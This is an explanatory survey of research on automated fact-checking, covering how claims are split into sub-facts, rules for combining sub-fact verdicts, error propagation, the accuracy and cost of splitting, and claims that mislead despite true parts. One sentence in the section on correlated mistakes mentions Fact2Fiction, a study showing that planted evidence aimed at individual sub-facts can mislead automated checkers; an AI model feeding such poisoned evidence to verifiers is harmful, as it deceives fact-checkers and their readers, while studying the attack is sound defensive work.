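*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which is about AI agents' confidence in their own work, objects to ordinary and geometric averages on similar grounds. High scores can make up for a failed requirement, and adding a requirement doesn't have to lower the result. The harmonic mean has a milder form of the same problem. The paper proposes multiplying the scores instead, and in a comparison on one set of agent tasks, the product matched actual success rates better than the other rules. For fact-checking, though, multiplying has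 the same drawback as the strict rule, since ten sub-facts with scores of 0.9 each give a product of only 0.35.

Another option is to report the share of sub-facts that are supported, as *FActScore* does for biographies. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) tried this on 50 political claims, scoring each by the share of its sub-questions answered "yes". One claim with two yeses and two noes was rated "half-true" instead of the correct "barely-true", because the score gave equal weight to questions that weren't equally important. In a few cases, a "yes" was evidence against the claim.

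The share of correct sub-facts is a poor guide to whether a whole text is correct. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), after one method filtered doubtful sub-facts out of AI-written answers, 45% of the remaining sub-facts were correct, but no answer was entirely correct.

A language model can also weigh the sub-fact labels to reach a verdict. Akhter and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B the claim, the sub-facts, their labels and the evidence, and had it produce the final verdict. In principle, such a model can ignore a label that conflicts with the evidence, or give more weight to a more important sub-fact. It can also treat a false sub-fact as unimportant. The researchers didn't compare this method with fixed rules, so their results can't show whether the weighing helps.

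### One claim, several verdicts

An example from *MiniCheck* shows how much the rules can differ. The claim is that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The evidence is an interview in which an expert named Trippler accepts weather as an excuse but not labour problems.

The claim has four sub-facts: what the airlines argue about weather, what they argue about labour, and the experts' disagreement on each. The interview supports all of them except the disagreement about weather. Suppose a verifier gives that one a score of 0.3 and the other three 0.95 each:

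| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every sub-fact must be supported | one fails | unsupported |
| Product, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.26 | unsupported |
| Harmonic mean, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.62 | supported |
| Share of supported sub-facts | 3 of 4 | 75%, with no true or false |
| Three-way label in WiCE | mixed | partially supported |
| Three-valued rule, if the verifier finds the weather remark too vague | one unknown | not enough information |
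| Language model weighs the judgements | not fixed in advance | could be any of these |

"Supported" is the worst of these results for someone deciding whether to publish the sentence, because the interview contradicts the view that the sentence attributes to experts. The 75% is more useful for comparing the accuracy of two language models over hundreds of such sentences.

### Letting the checker abstain

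The three-valued rule is the one that Aly and colleagues use, where an unknown sub-fact leaves the claim undecided unless another sub-fact is refuted.

Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST Agents*, apply the idea to claims with other structures. A language model lists the sub-facts and writes a logical formula that connects them with "and", "or", "not" or "if … then", and a program works out the verdict. The formula matters because the strict rule would reject an either-or claim whenever one alternative was false. A correct rule for "or" errs towards accepting claims instead, because it rejects a false either-or claim only if the verifier rejects every alternative, which again has probability $p^n$.

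Abstention helps most when the verifier abstains on sub-facts it would otherwise have got wrong. Suppose a verifier that would be right on 90% of sub-facts and wrong on 10% instead answers "uncertain" on half of the ones it would get wrong. For a true claim with three sub-facts, the chance of a wrong "false" verdict falls from 27.1% to 14.3%, and the chance of an "uncertain" verdict is 12.8%. If one of the three sub-facts is false, the chance of a wrong "true" verdict falls from 8.1% to 4.1%.

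Real verifiers also abstain on sub-facts they could have judged correctly. Gaddam and colleagues report that frequent abstention limited their system's performance, but Akhter and colleagues found that abstention harmed final verdicts less than wrong labels did.

### When one mistake brings others with it

All of these calculations assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent. If they aren't, the accuracy on single sub-facts only limits how often all the judgements can be right. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* uses the standard limits, called Fréchet bounds. For $n$ judgements that are each correct with probability $p$,

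$$\max(0,\ np - (n-1)) \ \le\ P(\text{all correct}) \ \le\ p.$$

With three sub-facts and $p = 0.9$, the strict rule gives these results:

| Where the mistakes fall | Correct verdicts on true claims | Correct verdicts on claims with one false sub-fact |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same claim | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Independently | 72.9% | 91.9% |
| Always all three together | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The 100% score on verdicts overstates how well the verifier checks sub-facts. On one claim in ten, it gets all three sub-facts wrong. It accepts the false one but rejects the two true ones, so it still reaches the correct verdict of "false".

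True sub-facts can also cluster in the same claims. In the development set of WiCE, sources support 55.8% of the sub-facts and 33.0% of the whole claims. Claims average 2.7 sub-facts each, so if sub-facts were supported independently of each other, only about 20% of whole claims would be supported. Supported sub-facts therefore tend to occur together, but this doesn't show that a verifier's mistakes do.

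Mistakes can cluster when sub-facts share a source. A checker that uses the same outdated page for every part of a claim can get several parts wrong. Akhter and colleagues found that wrong labels did more harm when each sub-fact came with all of the claim's evidence than when it came with its own. Several pages may also repeat one original report, and a rule that treats them as independent will produce overconfident verdicts. One rule in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) therefore discounts overlapping paragraphs more heavily as their number grows. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Fact2Fiction* that planted evidence aimed at individual sub-facts can also mislead automated checkers.

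Adding more verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent verifiers are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, and the strict rule then recognises 91.8% of true claims with three sub-facts, up from 72.9% with one verifier. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 72.9%. *JuryProbe* (2026) warns about panels of AI judges that unanimously accept a false claim. A system that sends only disputed claims for closer checking will miss these cases. Gaddam and colleagues use a jury of four AI "personas", including a cautious one that prefers official sources and one that looks for faulty causal reasoning. But all four read the same evidence, so a bad search can mislead the whole jury.

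Checking one sub-fact can also depend on the answer to another. ProgramFC's method for the Russell claim needs three lookups followed by two checks. If each step is right 90% of the time when the earlier steps were right, all five are right only 59% of the time. A mistake in the first lookup gives the wrong film, and the later checks will then probably fail even though the claim is true.

*Reasoning-CV* points out that a bad split can make the verdict wrong even if the verifier judges every sub-fact on the list correctly. This could happen with a wrong author in the *Horizon* example.

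Hu and colleagues combine these sources of error in a simple model of when splitting is worthwhile. They estimate the accuracy with and without splitting as

$$A_{\text{split}} = A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r), \qquad A_{\text{whole}} = A(k_o)(1-e_r),$$

where $A(k)$ is the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, $k_d$ is the average complexity of the sub-facts and $k_o$ that of the original claim. $E_d$ is the error from splitting, $e_r$ is the error from one search, and $E_r$ is the accumulated error from all the searches.

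The model is rough, since it has no separate term for the strict rule's $p^n$ and Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms individually. Still, it gives a sense of how much splitting must improve the verifier's accuracy to be worthwhile. If 5% of searches fail independently, three searches give $E_r = 14.3\%$. Even if the split is perfect, a verifier whose accuracy $A(k_o)$ on whole claims is 75% would then need about 83% accuracy on the simpler sub-facts to break even.

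## Does splitting make automated checking more accurate?

Splitting sometimes makes automated checking more accurate, though less often than its popularity suggests. In published tests, it has helped most with long texts and weak verifiers. It has often reduced accuracy when a strong verifier checked a short claim.

Splitting a claim can make evidence easier to find, because a search on one sub-fact can find a page that a search on the whole claim would miss. It also gives the verifier less to process at once, and when a claim fails, it lets an editor see which part failed. In early results, Kamoi and colleagues got better verdicts on Wikipedia claims after splitting them, and careful splitting also helped in the BiDeV tests.

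### Almost no change for GPT-4

*MiniCheck* reported one of the first results that conflicted with earlier findings. It used about 13,000 statements, most of them written by AI. Each came with the documents to check it against, so splitting could help only with judging the statements, not with finding evidence.

The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 50 out of 100.

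GPT-4 scored 75.3 on undivided claims and 75.6 when it judged the sub-facts separately under the strict rule, but the cost of the whole test rose from $107 to $212. Of seven smaller verifiers, four gained 0.1 to 1.2 points from splitting and three lost 1.4 to 3.3. Claims typically had two to four sub-facts, so splitting multiplied the time and cost by roughly two to four. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

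MiniCheck-FT5, the best of the small verifiers, was among those that became less accurate when claims were split, possibly because of how it was trained. GPT-4 wrote training documents in which each fact of a claim followed only from two sentences taken together, and then versions with one of those sentences missing. A model trained on such pairs has to learn to check every fact in a claim in one pass, so splitting the claim first adds little.

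The paper notes that this result is limited because the evidence for one of its collections came from searches on individual sub-facts. Splitting may still be necessary to find the evidence, even if a good verifier can then judge the whole claim at once.

### Long texts gain and short ones lose

Hu and colleagues tried to explain why such results conflicted. They compared undivided text with the output of three splitters, all run with GPT-4o-mini: FActScore's, VeriScore's, and Kamoi and colleagues' Claim-Split. They tested these on 382 Wikipedia claims, 400 political claims from PolitiFact, 184 ChatGPT answers and 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Unlike *MiniCheck*, they searched for evidence on each sub-fact separately, using Wikipedia for the Wikipedia claims and Google for the rest.

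They also varied the verifier. AlignScore was the weakest. MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of the models above, did better, and GPT-4o-mini was the strongest. These are the balanced accuracies on two of the collections:

| Text and verifier | Undivided | VeriScore | Claim-Split | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck-7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
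| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck-7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

In the second row, a verifier that was right about 80% of the time on whole claims lost 3 to 9 points when it checked them in pieces. AlignScore gained about two points from FActScore's splits, but it was barely better than guessing with or without them.

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and hurts strong ones. They cite an earlier study in which splitting made ChatGPT a more accurate verifier and GPT-4 a less accurate one. Their own results are slightly less consistent, since GPT-4o-mini, the strongest verifier, gained two points in balanced accuracy from VeriScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers, although its F1 fell by about the same amount. There were only 184 answers, so a two-point change reflects just a handful of verdicts.

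The choice of measure matters even more in the third row. With Claim-Split, MiniCheck-7B's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers barely changed, but its F1 rose from 48 to 68. F1 can rise when a checker answers "supported" more often, even if it gets no better at telling supported answers from unsupported ones. The harmonic mean, which Hu and colleagues used to combine the scores, does become more lenient as the number of sub-facts grows.

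Their explanation for the conflict is the trade-off in the formula from the previous section. Shorter statements are easier to judge, but each one brings another search that can fail and another chance of a bad split. If that is right, splitting should pay off as the text gets longer. To test this, they joined between one and nine statements from the Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts and told GPT-4o exactly how many sub-facts to produce. The F1 scores, here out of 1, include these:

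| Statements in the text | Undivided | 3 sub-facts | 6 sub-facts | 9 sub-facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

A single statement only gets worse with splitting. A text of five statements gains 11 points from being in three parts, then loses some of that gain as the parts multiply. The GATS claim, with its three sub-facts, is closest to the second row, where the best split adds three points. (The comparison is loose, because the statements in this test were separate sentences.)

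Another of their tests is less convincing. They lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before them, and the splitters then scored 0.1 to 1.0 points above the undivided text rather than below it. But the undivided score had fallen from 80.0 to 55.5. Each lengthened text also kept the original claim's label, although nobody had checked whether the evidence supported the added sentences.

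### How much of the damage comes from bad splits

Hu and colleagues identified the four typical faults described earlier by examining cases where the verdict on the undivided text was right but the verdict after splitting was wrong.

GPT-4o then counted the faults in a larger sample from two splitters. FActScore's often splits too finely, and VeriScore's tends to leave things out. For example, one answer about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter ended with a sentence saying that the plane's success would depend on its combat performance and the needs of the Russian military. FActScore's splitter produced the vague sub-fact "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military", while VeriScore's dropped the whole sentence.

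Some of this can be fixed. When a model listed the faults in a split and then revised it, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 with FActScore's splits and from 67.3 to 68.3 with VeriScore's. It scored 65.3 on undivided answers, so even the strongest verifier in the study gained from splitting when the splits were good enough. On the political claims, the same revision added only about half a point.

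*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends deleting any sub-fact that the original sentence doesn't support, as an easier fix. On AI-written biographies, this removed an average of 0.2 sub-facts per biography for one splitting method and 4 for another. The paper also found that FActScore's accuracy score for the same text changes with the splitting method, so scores from different methods are hard to compare.

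### Evidence for each sub-fact

In all of these tests, a wrong verdict could come from either a bad search or a bad split. Akhter and colleagues removed the search by fixing the evidence in advance. They took 399 composite rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking-news events, and news articles from within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours in FActScore's style, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand, leaving 1,169 sub-facts.

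Three doctoral students labelled every sub-fact true, false or unverified, and marked the smallest set of sentences in the articles that justified the label. The marked sentences made it possible to compare two ways of supplying evidence. With *matched* evidence, each sub-fact comes with its own marked sentences. With *repeated* evidence, each sub-fact is followed by all of the claim's evidence.

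Qwen3-14B then gave a verdict of true or false on each rumour. The researchers left out the rumours whose own label was "unverified", about 31% of the total, which left roughly 274.

The main measure was macro-F1. For each label $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the model's $c$ verdicts that are correct, and recall $R_c$ is the share of the real $c$ cases that it finds. The F1 for that label and the macro-F1 over the two labels are

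$$F_c = \frac{2 P_c R_c}{P_c + R_c}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{F_{\text{true}} + F_{\text{false}}}{2}.$$

The rarer label counts as much as the common one. About 70% of the remaining rumours were true, so a checker that always answered "true" would have an F1 of 0.83 on true rumours and 0 on false ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.41. The results look modest against that figure:

| What Qwen3-14B received | Labels on the sub-facts | Macro-F1 |
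|---|---|---|
| Undivided claim, all its evidence | – | 0.564 |
| Sub-facts, repeated evidence | correct | 0.587 |
| Sub-facts, repeated evidence | none | 0.581 |
| Sub-facts, repeated evidence | predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 |
| Sub-facts, matched evidence | correct | 0.627 |
| Sub-facts, matched evidence | none | 0.549 |
| Sub-facts, matched evidence | predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 |

The best score, 0.627, is clearly higher than the score for the undivided claim. Where the two set-ups disagreed, splitting corrected about twice as many verdicts as it made wrong. But in the higher-scoring set-up, the model already has the correct label for every sub-fact, which is most of what a fact-checker is trying to find out. So 0.627 is an upper bound on what this model could score with this kind of splitting, and a working system could not count on reaching it.

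The upper bound is also low. If a rumour were true exactly when all its sub-facts were true, correct labels on the sub-facts would nearly settle the verdict. Either Qwen combined the labels badly, or the truth of these rumours didn't follow from their sub-facts in any simple way. Applying a strict rule to the same labels would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Without the labels, matched evidence scored 0.549, slightly worse than the undivided claim, but its balanced accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.622 compared with 0.607.

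With labels that Qwen predicted itself, matched evidence gave 0.596, which looks like a realistic gain over 0.564. But the scores with predicted labels seem to come only from a smaller test portion, probably about 55 rumours, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. People had also picked out the evidence for each sub-fact. A fully automatic system would have to do that itself, and Akhter and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to making splitting work.

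The rows with repeated evidence are closer to what a system could do alone. In those rows, adding predicted labels lowered the score from 0.581 with no labels to 0.434, barely above always answering "true". The model's mistakes on the sub-facts seem to have misled it when it judged the whole claim.

Two other collections had no human labels or matched sentences, so the researchers could only test sub-facts with repeated evidence and no labels. Splitting lowered macro-F1 by 0.067, from 0.755 to 0.688, on 1,181 composite claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and supplies 6 to 10 sources per claim. On 163 claims about COVID-19, it lowered the score by 0.011, which could easily be chance.

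### Is it better to abstain than to guess?

Akhter and colleagues also compared Qwen's sub-fact labels with those of a graph neural network, a much smaller model that represents tweets and evidence as points in a network and learns from the links between them. Its macro-F1 on sub-facts was much lower, at 0.458 compared with Qwen's 0.569. Yet with matched evidence, its labels led to almost the same final score, 0.584 compared with 0.596.

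The researchers attribute this to abstention. The network answered "unverified" for 35% of sub-facts and Qwen for 16%. Their figures imply the following for every 100 sub-facts that really were true or false:

| | Qwen3-14B | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 55 | 42 |
| Wrong label | 30 | 25 |
| "Unverified" | 14 | 33 |

When they gave a definite answer, the two were about equally accurate (65% and 63%). The network gave 13 or 14 fewer correct labels per 100, but also 5 fewer wrong ones, and the final verdicts were almost as accurate. That makes sense if an "unverified" label prompts the model to return to the evidence, while a wrong label misleads it.

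The paper's abstract goes further and states that abstention "significantly reduces error propagation", but the results are too weak to support this. The network's labels produced verdicts about as good as Qwen's, and its score varied far more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.120 compared with 0.036. With repeated evidence, both predictors did badly. The network also found only 4% of the false sub-facts, while Qwen found 31%. The comparison does show that accuracy on sub-facts is a poor guide to accuracy on whole claims.

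### Fitting the split to the verifier

If the best size for a sub-fact depends on the verifier, a splitter could learn that size from the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) first tested whether verifiers differ in this way. They took single facts from AI-written biographies and repeatedly merged them in pairs to get statements with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. For each size, they measured the verifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false".

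Verifiers differed in how many facts a statement contained when they were most confident. With retrieved passages, the number was one for a verifier based on Llama 3, two for an older Llama model, and four for a small model trained for the task. A splitter that always aims for single facts would suit only the first.

The DyDecomp method trains a small program to decide, at each step, whether to split a statement in two or leave it whole. The program earns a reward if the verifier is more confident about the pieces than it was about the original. The method uses confidence in place of accuracy because nobody has labelled the new pieces. In the paper's data, the two were strongly correlated (0.88).

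For claims with two or four facts, DyDecomp raised confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with four existing ways of splitting. The average accuracy gain of 0.12 given in the paper's abstract applies only to text from PerplexityAI, an AI search engine. On text from ChatGPT, accuracy barely changed or fell. For example, on four-fact ChatGPT claims checked with retrieved passages, DyDecomp's accuracy was 0.652, compared with 0.844 for FActScore's splitter.

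Lu and colleagues think the ChatGPT claims were too hard for the verifier, but another explanation also fits their table. Several older splitters have identical accuracies on the four-fact claims: 0.835 on ChatGPT text and 0.392 on PerplexityAI text. This would be expected if the strict rule had made the system reject every claim, in which case 0.835 and 0.392 are the shares of false claims in the two collections. A splitter that makes fewer pieces gives the strict rule fewer chances to reject a claim, so it would look better where most claims are true and worse where most are false, as it does in the results.

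A later comparison in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* adds some support. The paper reran DyDecomp on the Bing Chat answers, where it recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Across all the paper's tests, DyDecomp produced an average of 1.7 sub-facts per text, so it was hardly splitting the texts.

That paper's own splitter, DAD, is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its training has two stages. It first imitates splits written by a much larger Llama model, and then practises on its own and receives a reward with three parts: one for correct formatting, one for the quality of the sub-facts according to an AI judge, and one for the verifier's result. The last part is

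$$r = 1 - (\bar p - \ell)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the sentence is really supported and 0 if it isn't, and $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities for the sub-facts. DAD therefore learns from whether the verifier was right, while DyDecomp learns only from how sure it was.

Versions of the model trained with neither the imitation stage nor a reward for quality made fewer, larger sub-facts. These versions did better on biographies, which resembled the training data, but worse on the ChatGPT answers.

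DAD's reported macro-F1 averaged 71.75 out of 100 across six tests, compared with 69.76 for VeriScore's splitter, 65.91 for DyDecomp and 65.51 for FActScore's splitter. The same small model scored 69.17 with DAD's instructions but no training. An untrained model about 50 times larger scored 71.07.

These averages need correcting because at least one of the figures in them can't be a macro-F1. DyDecomp's figure on the Bing Chat answers is 67.6, but with DyDecomp the checker finds only 8% of the unsupported answers, so its F1 for that label can't be above 15 and its macro-F1 can't be above about 56. Balanced accuracy is the safer comparison, and on that measure DAD scores 71.4 and VeriScore's splitter 69.6.

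The gains are also uneven, since they come from the biographies. On the ChatGPT and Bing Chat answers, DAD's F1 was about a point lower than the untrained model's. With a verifier it hadn't trained with, DAD still beat the untrained model in five of six tests, though both models did very badly on the Bing Chat answers.

Neither paper's main comparison includes the undivided claim, so the comparisons show that one way of splitting can beat another, but not whether splitting helps. The closest evidence comes from combining two studies. On the ChatGPT answers, with MiniCheck-7B as verifier and Google for the search, DAD's balanced accuracy was 56.4. Hu and colleagues got 56.8 with the same verifier and no splitting. The searches took place at different times, so the gap means little, but there is no sign of a gain from splitting.

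### What splitting costs

Checking an undivided claim takes one search, and the verifier compares the claim with $k$ passages. Splitting it into $n$ sub-facts requires a call to the splitter, $n$ searches and up to $nk$ comparisons between a sub-fact and a passage. The GATS claim has three sub-facts, so with three passages per search, splitting raises the number of comparisons from three to as many as nine.

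Longer texts require many more comparisons. *MiniCheck* gives the example of AI-written biographies of 110 to 150 words, which contain 26 to 41 sub-facts. Checking each sub-fact against five passages takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. The Bing Chat answers are longer still, and FActScore's splitter produces an average of 73 sub-facts per answer, compared with 31 for DAD.

Whether the extra cost matters depends on the verifier. MiniCheck-FT5 checked all 13,000 test statements for $0.24, and even four times that amount is negligible. With a large commercial model the extra cost is significant, as GPT-4's bill showed, and the additional searches take time and money with any verifier.

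Splitting a claim can be worth the extra work even when accuracy stays the same. *MiniCheck* suggests splitting to find which part of a claim is wrong, since its own verifiers return a score with no explanation.

### Newer models

The verifiers in these tests are old or small by October 2026 standards. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and Qwen3-14B was never among the most capable models. A search found no comparison of split and undivided claims that used a frontier model from 2026.

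The most recent comparison found is by Tran and colleagues, from June 2026. Splitting claims with their system added between 0.2 points on FEVER and 25.8 on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. The verifier was Qwen3-8B, a small model with extra training for the task, so the result fits the view that weaker verifiers have more to gain, but it doesn't show whether splitting would help a frontier model.

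The trade-off Hu and colleagues describe doesn't support a firm prediction either. A stronger verifier has less trouble checking a whole claim, so splitting helps it less, but newer models also split better. Kartáč and colleagues found only a few, mostly minor faults in Gemini 3 Flash's splits, so bad splits should do less harm than they did with GPT-4o-mini. The search for evidence may matter more than the strength of the verifier or the quality of the splits. In the rumour study, splitting helped most when each sub-fact had its own evidence, and a newer model might be able to find that evidence without help from the three doctoral students.

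## Can every sub-fact be true and the claim still mislead?

Yes, and even a perfect verifier wouldn't prevent it. In a campaign speech in August 2020, Joe Biden said that violent crime fell by 15% while he was vice president, and that the murder rate was up 26% that year under Donald Trump. Both figures were correct, but PolitiFact rated the claim "half-true" because the figures came from different periods and were not directly comparable.

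*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* uses this claim as its opening example. Its stated and implied sub-facts are roughly these:

| Sub-fact | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime fell by 15% while Biden was vice president | stated | supported |
| The murder rate rose by 26% in 2020 | stated | supported |
| The two figures cover comparable periods | implied | refuted |
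| The two figures measure comparable things | implied | refuted |
| Trump was responsible for the rise in murders | implied | not settled by the figures |

The first figure covers eight years and the second covers part of one. Violent crime also includes robbery and assault, which are far more common than murder.

A splitter that keeps to the wording would list only the first two sub-facts, and by the usual tests that is a good split, because the two together cover everything the claim states. But if $C$ is what Biden stated and $M$ is what a listener was likely to conclude, then

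$$s_1 \land s_2 \Rightarrow C, \qquad\text{but}\qquad s_1 \land s_2 \not\Rightarrow M.$$

A test that compares the list with $C$ cannot detect that anything is missing.

### What a literal list leaves out

A claim can also mislead by implying a cause, sometimes with only the word "after". One example in FEVER's *The Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop* (2025), a volume of research papers, is the claim that US Treasury revenues increased after the 2017 tax cuts. Revenue in dollars was higher in fiscal year 2018 than in 2017, but it was 1.6% lower after adjusting for inflation. Neither figure shows the effect of the tax cuts, since revenue might have grown more without them. A better test is to compare actual revenue with a forecast that assumes no tax cuts. Revenue in 2018 was well below the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from January 2017, before the cuts became law.

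A claim can also imply a link between two facts. According to a Facebook post in January 2021, Nancy Pelosi put $1.25 million into Tesla shares one day before Biden ordered the whole federal fleet to go electric. The post doesn't mention insider trading, but it clearly implies it by putting the two events together. People who used PolitiFact's summary to split the claim into questions answered "unknown" to both questions about the stated parts and "no" to the one about improper insider trading. Checking only the stated parts would therefore have ended in "not enough information" and missed the accusation that made the post worth checking.

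### How ClaimDecomp collected implied questions

The Pelosi example comes from ClaimDecomp, the dataset behind the 2022 paper on literal and implied questions. The researchers took claims from PolitiFact and kept those with more than three verbs, a rough sign of complexity. Eight freelancers with experience in literature or politics then wrote yes-no questions about the claims. Each claim came with the paragraph in which PolitiFact's journalists justified their rating, and the freelancers wrote the questions that this paragraph answered. Two people worked on each of 1,200 claims, which produced 6,555 questions.

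The researchers sorted the questions for 100 of these claims. They called a question literal if somebody could ask it after reading only the claim, and implied if it took extra knowledge. Claims had about two literal questions and one implied question on average, so a purely literal list would omit about a third of what the annotators considered relevant. The implied questions were of four kinds:

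| What the question requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | 38.8% | Did Obama's election cause the stock market crash that came with it? |
| Context | 37.6% | Do mail-in ballots carry a greater risk of fraud? |
| The speaker's unstated meaning | 16.5% | Were Pelosi's purchases insider trading? |
| Care with statistics | 7.1% | Does the country with the most gun deaths also have the highest rate? |

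The researchers then trained T5-3B, a fairly small language model, to write the questions itself. Given only the claim and its speaker, date and setting, it recovered 74% of the literal questions but 18% of the implied ones. When it also had the journalists' paragraph, it recovered 95% of the literal questions and 50% of the implied ones.

A current model knows far more about politics and would probably do better than 18%. But the model that scored 18% found nearly three times as many implied questions once it had the paragraph, so missing information caused much of the difficulty. A checker who starts from the claim doesn't have that paragraph, because checkers write it last. Akhter and colleagues describe ClaimDecomp's method as reverse-engineering, so they split their own rumours without knowing the evidence.

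The annotators might also have agreed less without the paragraph. On average, 18.4% of one annotator's questions had no equivalent in the other's list. That is fairly good agreement, but both had read the same summary, so the figure measures how consistently people can recover a journalist's reasoning, which is easier than agreeing on what a politician implied.

Good questions did help to find evidence. When the researchers searched PolitiFact's full articles for relevant paragraphs, their best method scored 36.9 F1 with the original claim, 44.7 with the model's questions and 59.6 with the annotators' questions. Part of the annotators' lead came from having written their questions from a paragraph in the same articles. The researchers conclude that splitting the claim and searching for evidence have to alternate, because a checker needs evidence to think of the right questions and those questions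 to find more evidence.

### Cherry-picked evidence in AVeriTeC

Another way to handle misleading claims is to give them their own label. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 real claims with evidence written as questions and answers. It adds the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". The new label covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that rely on selected facts.

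*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In November 2020, the US congressman Morgan Griffith said that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017. But carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, and the annotators labelled the claim "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking".

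That label is debatable. Even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4%, emissions would still have been 9% lower than in 2007. The claim is cherry-picked only if "in previous years" implies that the fall had continued, and the annotators had to decide whether the phrase implies that.

The annotators in this project also began with published fact-checks. One person wrote questions, answered them from the article and other sources, and chose a verdict. A second person chose a verdict after seeing only the claim and those answers. If the two disagreed, another two people repeated the process, and the claim was dropped if the second pair also disagreed. Dropping these claims makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removes some of the claims whose implications are hardest to agree on.

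In the shared task, a 2025 competition, seven teams ran their systems on 1,000 new claims. A system earned a point only if it found adequate evidence and gave the right verdict. The winner scored 33.17% overall, with 40% on refuted claims, 18% on supported claims and 6% on conflicting or cherry-picked ones. Only 17 claims had this last label, so the winner earned a point on about one of them. One other team did equally well on these claims, and the other five scored zero on them.

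With so few examples, a team could ignore the label with almost no effect on its score, and some did. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), an entry in the previous year's competition, had tried a separate detector for cherry-picking, but the detector failed to learn from the few examples available. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a winning score of 0.5455 out of 1 for the newest competition in the series. That competition used claims that combine images and text, so the two scores aren't comparable.

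The 2025 systems had to run on a single graphics processor, but models without that limit also struggle with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested four newer models on 150 AVeriTeC claims that have the fourth label. The models were given evidence that people had collected, so a failed search couldn't explain a mistake. Mistral Small 4 still answered "supported" or "refuted" for 21% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra for 29%, Claude Sonnet 5 for 30% and gpt-oss-120b for 48%.

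These rates came from a prompt that explained the fourth label in detail and gave three examples. When the prompt only named the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%, a bigger difference than the choice of model made.

In a separate query, Xu asked the models whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 identified both in about two thirds of the cases where they had given a one-sided verdict. The other two models did not answer this question reliably enough to interpret. Making the models list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict reduced the errors for three of the four, but many remained. For the strongest model, most of the improvement came with more mistakes of the opposite kind, in which it called one-sided evidence conflicting.

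Some of the supposed errors may be defensible. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed reasonably well on verdicts overall, but nobody has reported how well they agreed on this label. Xu began an independent review but did not finish it.

### What fact-checkers do that a list doesn't capture

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents for *Show Me the Work*, asking how they work and what they would need from automated tools. Several of the tasks the fact-checkers described have no obvious place in a fixed list of sub-facts, though the sample is small and people's accounts of their own work can be incomplete.

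**Judging sources** was central to their work. They looked for court records, official data and original footage, and avoided news reports that interpret such material. They also asked whether a dataset covered the right period, whether its methods were sound and how it compared with other sources. Automated systems usually judge each document separately, so they can label two sub-facts "supported" even when one rests on official statistics and the other on a blog post.

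Fact-checkers often have to contact an official or an academic to get evidence that isn't online. One participant asked environmental experts whether a figure was realistic. A checking system can label a sub-fact "not enough information" when it lacks online evidence, but the fact-checker also needs to know what is missing and who might have it. People in the study by He and colleagues did not face this problem because the system gave them Wikipedia passages.

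Deciding what the speaker meant takes cultural and social knowledge, and a Ukrainian journalist doubted that AI could deal with distorted quotations or misplaced emphasis. Another participant summed up the explanation to readers of a misleading claim as "this doesn't prove what you think". To write that explanation, a fact-checker has to judge what readers think the claim proves.

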